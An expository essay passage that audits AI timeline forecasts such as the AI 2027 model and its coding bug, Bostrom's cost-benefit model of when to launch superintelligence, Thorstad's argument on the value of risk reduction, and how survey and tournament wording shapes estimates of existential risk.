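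A bug that Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 accounts for this conflict. Their model uses a multiplier for the speed of research, which might start at 1.1 and reach 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. They meant to make the part above 1 grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there, the multiplier should be

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87.

The code left out the subtraction and made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gives

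1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06.

In the model, AI therefore sped up research far too much in the middle years, which brought the median date forward by about nine months. When the model is run into the past, the multiplier should approach 1 if early AI gave no help, but the bug makes it fall towards zero, so past progress looks too slow. The backward run had exposed the fault six months before the disclosure, though titotal attributed it to the choice of equation rather than a coding error.

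Once titotal included the speed-up, the forecast's shrinking curve also missed METR's historical data badly, and its "exponential" curve fit only loosely. titotal then fitted two other accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points. Both fit almost perfectly, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months of work at that date. Even a close fit to the past would not have justified the forecast, because it can't show which of these futures to expect.

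titotal found that the code for the benchmarks-and-gaps method never used a curve that featured prominently in the write-up. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted this S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, and it pointed to 2026 as the year AI would match the best humans. The simulation instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first alleged concealment in the write-up, but withdrew the accusation after finding the ranges in a table.

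The curve also depended on a guess about the ceiling where it levels off, which is hard to estimate from early data. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, above the target score of 1.5. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year, but every value in that range is above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached the target.

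Finally, a graph that the team had circulated as the prediction of *AI 2027* did not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%, and it omitted METR's two earliest data points. When Lifland plotted actual simulations in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, they looked different from the graph.

### Errors conceded, conclusion defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. They also dropped an argument for acceleration that turned out to support the opposite conclusion. The argument was that growth would be faster because companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. But a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. If the delay falls from seven months to one,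 the public sees six months of old progress early.

In defense of the forecast, the forecasters said that their updated model still gave superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, even with no built-in acceleration. They justified setting inputs by hand by saying that nobody has data for many of the factors that matter. They had the stronger argument about RE-Bench, because an S-curve fitted without an assumed ceiling levels off at about 0.5, even though METR already had solutions that scored 1.0.

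The reply was weakest on the speed-up from AI research, which was where the bug was. Lifland and Kokotajlo had not looked closely at that part of the critique, which mostly concerned the old version, and said the effect seemed intuitively reasonable. They first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the audit and agreed with titotal on several points, including the missing uncertainty. He added that wider error bars make very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. The nanosecond test showed that something was wrong, since nobody would expect a superhuman coder soon if AI could manage only nanosecond tasks. But Mowshowitz thought the problem was limited, because the acceleration was meant to start from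 2025 abilities and nobody would use the model with such a low starting point. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but the test still showed that the model's results depended very little on the measurement it was supposed to extend.

titotal and Mowshowitz disagreed mainly about how well supported a model must be before people act on it. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons or a good match with data. Mowshowitz replied that this is the standard of physics, and that people have to make decisions about AI whether or not a model meets it. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that arguments about AI doom need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz thought the episode was itself peer review, done in public with the code open. The process found real errors within about two months, but it depended on titotal, a volunteer who reported that they would have ignored the model if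 it had not become so popular.

### Acting on a model with known faults

titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on the model, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Defenders answered that carrying on as normal is also a bet, usually on an unstated model in which nothing much changes. Someone who saves a little less for retirement can recover if AI arrives late. In government, a plan that suits every date may not exist. A person who expects powerful AI in three years might join the current administration, while one who expects it in 30 might spend a decade building expertise.

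This is a good argument for taking early dates seriously, but it works largely because short and long timelines are both plausible, which titotal did not deny. The model is needed only when a decision depends on how likely 2027 is compared with, say, 2032, and its estimate of that relied heavily on the 10% reduction and a bug. A reader could reasonably hedge against early AI while giving almost no weight to the model's median.

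### From 2027 to 2030 and back

Another reader, Peter Johnson, had already prompted Lifland to revise the model before titotal's critique appeared. The largest change was to account for diminishing returns. The original model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast, even though good ideas get harder to find. Correcting this added 13 months to the median forecast from the time-horizon method and eight months to the one from benchmarks-and-gaps. Putting error bars on the 10% reduction added only about a month to each median, though the range around a median can widen even when the median barely changes.

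The milestones changed along with the dates:

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | August 2027 or December 2028, by method |
| May 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | February 2029 or March 2030, by method |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
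| November 2026 | All authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An automated coder is an easier target than a superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder target because it also has to choose and interpret experiments. Because the forecasts concern different milestones, Kokotajlo's move between April and August is not a delay of several months.

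By August 2026, the group had come to agree with part of titotal's argument. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the time-horizon approach had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, and people disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate. They turned to other measures, mainly how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

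METR then investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted the estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* story. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

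The new evidence also counted against their latest model. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. One of their methods kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure, and in those the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. This is a legitimate way to update if the model's structure is right and it missed only because of its inputs. If the structure is wrong, the remaining runs are a small and unusual sample from a faulty model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several drew on reports from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

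In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) reconsiders METR's findings after at first largely endorsing them. One concern is that, according to one model, if the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Another is that Anthropic staff said in informal polls that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster, when even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a gain of about 1.3 times and would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

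Multiplying Tadepalli's two figures, 1.24 and 1.12, gives about 1.4, which is within METR's range but well below its central estimate of two. Tadepalli also thinks the true effect of AI was larger than the OpenAI answers imply. The objection therefore weakens the case for a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI but doesn't establish a firm lower number. Tadepalli's other main point is that evidence that AI speeds up AI research doesn't show that an excellent AI researcher would soon become superhuman at everything else, where data may be much harder to collect.

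### Was the critique right, and was the forecast close?

titotal was mostly right about the model. The forecasters conceded that the graph was misleading, traced a mismatch titotal had found to a missing subtraction in the code, and later stopped relying on the method whose curve titotal had criticized. These criticisms of the model would hold even if a superhuman coder appeared in March 2027.

The evidence on the forecast's accuracy is mixed so far, but its estimate of the current doubling time has held up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon in 2025 at around 135 days, which is almost exactly the model's 4.5 months and much shorter than the long-run figure of about 210 days. titotal had criticised the team for using the recent pace instead of the long-run trend, and the team's choice now looks better. This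 doesn't show that the doubling time is shrinking, because the curves with shrinking and constant doubling times predicted nearly the same horizon for the first year. The two curves can't be checked much further, because METR's tasks have since become too easy for newer AI systems.

Progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they raised to 75% in July. At 65%, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But if METR's estimate is right, the acceleration at Anthropic puts one important quantity ahead of the scenario.

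Correcting the model's errors had moved its dates later, and then events moved the forecasts back towards 2027. A faulty model can give a good date if its faults offset something it left out, such as how quickly AI would begin to help with research. The date a superhuman coder arrives will also be weak evidence of the model's quality, because Lifland's original 80% range for the time-horizon method ran from 2025 to 2039 and so included both 2027 and 2037. titotal declined to offer a rival date but expressed confidence that AI could not set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone, which is easier to prove wrong than the model's range.

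## Checking models that weigh catastrophe against benefit

Some arguments weigh the probability of catastrophe against the benefits of success to calculate whether or when to build superintelligence. Unlike a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive or how likely it is to kill everyone, such a calculation is meant to show what people should do. It therefore depends partly on a judgement about what matters, which no evidence about AI can settle.

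A reviewer can find the assumption that decides the answer by replacing each assumption in turn with the one an informed opponent would choose and checking whether the recommendation changes. This is a sensitivity analysis that covers value judgments as well as factual assumptions.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. Superintelligence might cure ageing, so launching it could increase a person's expected years of life even though it might also kill them at once.

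### Where the 97% comes from

The simplest version offers only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which Bostrom gets by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounding. With it, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they live. At 0.07% a year, that gives 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone immediately with probability *p*, it raises life expectancy when

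(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

The arithmetic is right. The threshold depends on only two numbers, and changing the second one gives:

| Expected years of life after a successful launch | Launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% |
| 400 | 90% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 42 | 5% |

Anything above 400 years puts the threshold over 90%, so there is little point in arguing about whether 1,400 is correct. It matters more whether superintelligence would cure ageing or just improve medicine. Bostrom includes the 60-year case as an example of improved medicine without a cure.

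The *p* in this formula is the probability that everyone dies, so Carlsmith's 5%, which covers any permanent loss of human power, can't be used as its value. Bostrom points out that the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher than 97%, because such a system might not kill everyone. That is true if only life expectancy counts, but it ignores how people would live under such a system.

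### Choosing a launch date

The next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. People die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year, so after *t* years it is p₀e^(−rt). For a fall of 10% a year, r is 0.105. Expected remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

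The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Expected life is longest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If risk falls by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches 18.6%. Another year of research would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing an 81% chance of a very long life, which cancels the gain. Reaching this point takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50% and about eight months from 20%. The starting risk changes only the length of the wait. The remaining chance of extinction is 18.6% in both cases, so anyone who finds that unacceptable will object to both dates.

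Bostrom then adds three more assumptions. Discounting makes later years count for less, so at 3% a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about 5% of one today. Life after a successful launch might be better, for instance twice as good. Finally, each extra year might add less value than the one before. In the main version, a life's value is proportional to x^0.74, where *x* is its length after adjusting for quality and discounting. Doubling *x* then makes a life only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person should refuse a coin flip between doubling *x* and dying immediately.

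The waits in this table come from Bostrom's results, and the thresholds follow from the formulas:

| Assumptions, added in turn | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Wait if a 50% risk falls 10% a year | Wait if a 50% risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | None |
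| Diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The 97% figure therefore holds only in the simplest model. With discounting alone, the figure falls to 44%, because discounting shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years without superintelligence to about 18. When safety research is quick, the wait stays between about seven and 11 years whichever assumptions a reader chooses. When it is slow, changing the assumptions moves the answer from launching at once to waiting 29 years and back again. The exponent of 0.74 comes from health economics, but using it here is an extrapolation because nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years and 1,400.

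Bostrom's practical conclusion is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This comes from a model in which safety research speeds up once researchers can study the real system. Risk falls at 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for another five, and 2% a year after that.

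Across the eight scenarios and seven starting risks in this model, a pause is the best choice in 44 cases. In 32 of them, the pause ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The length of the recommended pause therefore depends mostly on how long Bostrom assumed the productive period would last. The general advice to pause when research is most productive is sensible, but the figure of about a year is only as well supported as the assumed schedule of progress.

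A further version adds safety tests, so the best plan changes from a fixed date to a rule for responding to the results. These tests can identify very dangerous systems but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

### Errors of calculation

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader who had re-coded the basic model reported a mistake in one of the paper's tables. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. The table has the same figure for an 80% risk, so this looks like a copying error. Correcting it doesn't change the overall pattern.

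Rerunning the model a year later gives a shorter wait, because the risk falls in the meantime. Starting from a risk of 50%, the wait is 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45% and the wait is 8.4 years. Another commenter wrongly claimed that the launch would never happen, arguing that if the model gives a wait of three years, people who run it again a year later will have the same life expectancy and get the same answer. Bostrom does describe a realistic way for a delay to go on indefinitely, in which each new group of decision-makers is young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

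### Disputed facts

The 1,400 years is an average over everyone alive, so it assumes that everyone gets the treatment. A commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the threshold would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. If one person in ten got the treatment, the threshold would be 77%. Bostrom discusses how the old and the young, or the rich and the poor, might prefer different launch dates, but treats the wider question of who would benefit as outside the paper's scope.

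Others objected that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. If it doubled the 40 years to 80, the now-or-never threshold would fall only from 97% to 94%, but the best launch date would change much more. With a starting risk of 50% that falls 10% a year, the wait would grow from 9.4 years to 15.3, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to 10%. Bostrom tested a much larger drop in death rates in the model with a pause, and found only modestly longer pauses at a 3% discount rate. A critic complained that the paper gives no probability for such a breakthrough. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far.

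The models also leave out outcomes worse than death, which amounts to giving them a probability of zero. One commenter feared that a few powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude permanently. If such a life lasted 1,400 years and were as bad as the hoped-for one is good, each percentage point of probability given to it would lower the 97% threshold by two points, because it would replace a large gain with an equally large loss. A 10% chance, for example, would lower the threshold to 77%.

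### Disputed values

The most common complaint was that the models count only people who are alive today. On this view, which philosophers call person-affecting, extinction is bad because it kills existing people, and the loss of all future generations does not make it worse. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of the discussion took place, objected that by the same reasoning, every previous generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued more narrowly that even if only existing people count, many of them want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and a count of healthy years leaves out most of that.

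Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more complicated view, so it was useful to work out what it implied. He also argued that concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two might roughly cancel out. This doesn't answer someone who cares about people not yet born. A defender of the paper replied that few people care much about them, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Such evidence can show what people value, but it can't show whether those values are right.

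The reader who re-coded the model also tested how much this premise matters by assuming that people would give up 10% of their expected lifespan for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, the recommended wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. With this fairly small concern for the future, the model recommends waiting at least four years in every case where Bostrom's basic version recommends launching immediately.

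An earlier model, in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), weighed the one-off danger of launching against the danger that something else destroys humanity during the wait. It therefore counts the harm of delay as the yearly risk to civilisation rather than the 2.5% of individuals who die. If that yearly risk is 0.1%, and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 38 years, which leaves a launch risk of 0.9%. If the yearly risk is 1%, the best wait is 17 years and the remaining launch risk is 8.7%. Binder also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks than these.

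Habryka also complained that this important premise was not prominent enough. Bostrom replied, "More up front than in the title?" The premise does appear in the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and in the abstract, which names the person-affecting stance. But Habryka was right that some sentences omit the condition. For example, the conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without limiting this to people who share the premise. This is a flaw in the presentation, and fixing it would not change any of the numbers.

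### The objection from footnote 21

In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A critic used this to compare two deals. The first has a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. In the second, a launch is certain to kill 97% of people, and the other 3% live 1,400 years. Life expectancy is 42 years in both cases, slightly more than the original 40, so the simple model favours either deal over doing nothing.

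Most people would find the second deal horrifying. The critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, since it will probably leave no survivors to have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance.

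These are reasonable grounds for treating the two deals differently, but they all depend on something other than life expectancy. The objection shows that a gain in life expectancy can't justify a decision by itself, not that the algebra is wrong. Bostrom accepts this in his reply.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström argued that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticised Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He expected most people to refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. A survey could test that prediction, but whether consent is necessary is a question of values. Someone who thinks it is necessary would reject a launch that most people had not agreed to, even if it raised everyone's life expectancy.

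### When high risk makes safety less valuable

People who count future generations often conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is worth almost any sacrifice, because so many lives could follow. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) challenges this conclusion. It argues that if the danger is high and stays high, humanity probably has a short future, so saving it from one disaster achieves less than it seems to.

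Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth an amount *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The value of the whole future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r.

If humanity gets through this century, it gains *v* and then faces the same future again, so survival is worth v + V, which equals v/r. Now suppose that a safety programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival rises by *fr*, and the gain is

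fr × v/r = fv.

The *r* cancels out because a higher risk leaves more risk to remove but less of a future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 1% or 20%, and removing it completely is worth only one century.

Each percentage point of risk reduction is worth less when risk is high. Reducing the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05*v*, while reducing it from 1% to zero is worth *v*. The gains can still be very large in ordinary terms. If a century contains ten billion lives, cutting its risk by a thousandth of its current level is worth ten million lives. This does not affect Gowers's figure of eight million lives, which counts only people alive now.

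The derivation is correct, so a critic has to reject one of its assumptions. One assumption is that every century is worth the same. If each century were worth 25% more than the last, the growth would exactly offset a 20% risk per century, and the sum would have no limit. Critics usually attack another assumption, that the risk stays constant.

### Whether the danger is temporary

The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period that will end if people survive it. Bostrom summarises one version by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies can already build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In another version, the main danger is the arrival of superintelligence. If that goes well, the superintelligence could help people prevent wars and defend against new weapons.

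The reply can change the result enormously, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table assumes a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period. It shows how many times more valuable a cut in this century's risk becomes than Thorstad's *fv*:

| Length of the dangerous period | Risk then falls to 10% per century | Risk then falls to 1% | Risk then falls to 0.1% |
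|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 5 centuries | 1.4 | 8.8 | 83 |
| 20 centuries | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such a large and lasting fall in risk. A protective superintelligence is a more specific reason than general progress, but it would have to keep working for a very long time. At a risk of 0.1% per century, humanity could expect to survive for about 100,000 years, and there is no evidence about whether any institution or machine could keep people safe for that long.

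Anyone who relies on superintelligence to end the dangerous period has also accepted a strong reason to build it eventually. They then disagree with Bostrom mainly about how long to wait, which depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk and how dangerous the world is in the meantime.

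## Experiments and surveys on how risk estimates are produced

Most inputs to the chains and models described so far are people's judgements. Researchers can test these judgements by measuring how much the estimates change when they reword the question, ask different people, or have people who disagree debate for weeks.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known experiment ran from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the experiment brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. According to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They worked through four stages of forecasting and debate, and the rules rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

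The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%. The two sets of figures are easy to mix up. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director first gives 6% and 1% as the figures for all causes, but later recalls them as the figures for AI.

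Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants exchanged millions of words, but neither group materially changed the other's views. The researchers suspect that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when a question is so distant that they will never be shown to be wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

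A sincere forecaster could also produce that pattern, because someone who expects superintelligence around 2045 and thinks it will probably kill everyone has no reason to forecast anything unusual for 2024. The medians also depend on whom the institute recruited. One reader objected that the experts included too many members of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. The superforecasters' median probability of AI causing extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but one of them initially forecast 21.9%.

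### One chance in fifteen million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

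People tend to give whole numbers when asked for a percentage, and the only whole number below 1% is zero. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible might therefore write 1% or 5%. The "1 in X" form makes tiny probabilities easy to express, but the lightning example may also have pulled people towards large values of X. The follow-up changed both the examples and the scale, so it can't show which of them mattered.

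The lower answer isn't necessarily more accurate. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 25,000, very roughly a hundredth of their estimate for AI. The public's answer for all causes combined was hundreds of times lower than the superforecasters' estimate for natural causes alone. The experiment shows that most of these respondents had no stable number in mind, so a poll is very weak evidence of the size of the public's p(doom).

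Experts may be less affected by the answer format. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with odds. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking half of a group of experts for a percentage and the other half for odds.

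Asking people about AI also suggests to them that it might be dangerous. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory that let people name threats in their own words. Only about 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch ones named AI.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

To reward good long-range forecasts without waiting until 2100, the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which people also predict what other forecasters will say and score points for getting close. If the superforecasters' median is 0.38%, someone who predicted a median of 0.5% does better than someone who predicted 5%. The organisers can calculate the scores as soon as everyone has answered.

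The method assumes that the other forecasters are trying to get the right answer and that participants can't coordinate. Under those conditions, the best way to predict the others' median is often to think hard about the evidence. But if the whole group shares a mistake, the highest score goes to whoever predicts that mistake. A participant who privately puts the risk at 30% can also score perfectly by correctly predicting that the others' median will be 0.38%, so the score measures how well participants predict each other's forecasts, not whether their own views are right.

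Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which rewards predicting others' forecasts, also tended to give the lowest probabilities of AI catastrophe. This doesn't show that the low estimates are more accurate, because people commonly assume that others think as they do. The medians were low, so that assumption would have given participants with low estimates an advantage. If most forecasters had said 20%, it would have favored the worried participants instead. Short-range accuracy doesn't show which estimates are better either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between it and beliefs about existential risk.

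### Answers that contradict each other

Prediction markets can give a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it, which is logically inconsistent. On Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, traders at one point gave a 56% chance that AI would cause a disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only 55% for one killing at least 1,000. Fewer than 15 people had traded on each question, so the most likely explanation is that nobody had bothered to correct the prices.

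Manifold had two markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, one at 13% and the other at 5%. Nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, which discourages people from making one. The 13% market was meant to get around this by closing before 2030 and letting traders profit from changes in the price. Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is very likely, created that market, and it may have attracted traders who agree with him. The eight-point difference could come from the rules, the traders or both.

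*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* looks at tournament participants who gave a probability of exactly zero. Between five and ten people, mostly superforecasters, did so on each of four extinction questions. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence could raise a probability of zero, even though it doesn't contradict anything else the person said. Some of them had probably just rounded down, which has little effect on a median but makes a geometric mean zero even if only one person does it.

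A reviewer can also put people's forecasts into a model and compare the result with their direct estimate. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when the computing power to train transformative AI will become affordable. With the superforecasters' forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms, and Cotra's estimate of how much computing is needed, the model gives about a 35% chance that this happens by 2070. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly about AI that makes the world economy grow more than 15% in a year, their median was 3.75%. They could reasonably reject Cotra's estimate of the computing needed, or doubt that affordable computing is enough, but anyone who stands by both the forecasts and the direct answer should be able to say which part of the model is wrong.

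### What AI researchers say when the wording changes

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 people took part and randomly chosen subsets of them saw different wordings of the questions. Any difference between the subsets' answers that is too large for chance must come from the wording.

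Forecast dates varied widely with how the question was asked. Some respondents named the year by which a machine would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues got a combined forecast of 2047 when they asked about all *tasks* and 2116 when they asked about all *occupations*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of nearly 70 years is hard to defend. The two questions also differed in other ways. People asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

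The extinction answers moved less:

| What the question asked about | Median |
|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% |

As in the 2022 survey, the narrower question about losing control got the higher median. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine. Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods confirms that each respondent saw only one of the three versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. The identical medians in the first two rows could mean that researchers expect nearly all the danger within a century, or that they used 5% as a round figure for a risk that is small but worth worrying about.

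The mean varied more between questions than the median did. On the question in the first row, the mean was 16.2%. Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of an extremely bad effect. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a mean of 9% and a median of 5% for "extremely bad". Having to reserve some of the 100% for good outcomes may have lowered the highest answers.

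### Who answered

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If the other 85% had all answered zero, the median risk estimate would have been zero. Grace thinks a large bias is unlikely because the invitation didn't mention risk, respondents received $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same 5% median as everyone else, so activists can't have produced that result. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had declined. Only a dozen answered, and two of them gave reasons that included disapproval of what such research might lead to.

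At least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, so well over a thousand researchers at leading venues thought the danger was at least that large. Whatever the people who declined the survey think, this is enough to refute the idea that people who work on AI don't take the danger seriously. It isn't enough to establish what the typical AI researcher thinks, still less the true risk.

Grace also answers the worry, raised by the lightning experiment, that people who answer "5%" really believe the chance is something like one in a million. Someone with such a low estimate would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave 10% or more, which is very unlikely to stand for a tiny number. This defends the median well, though Grace accepts that some answers of 0% and 1% may stand for much smaller fractions.

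Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a series of headlines about researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out the part of the survey question about disempowerment. Grace says some written answers suggest that respondents had outcomes other than extinction in mind.

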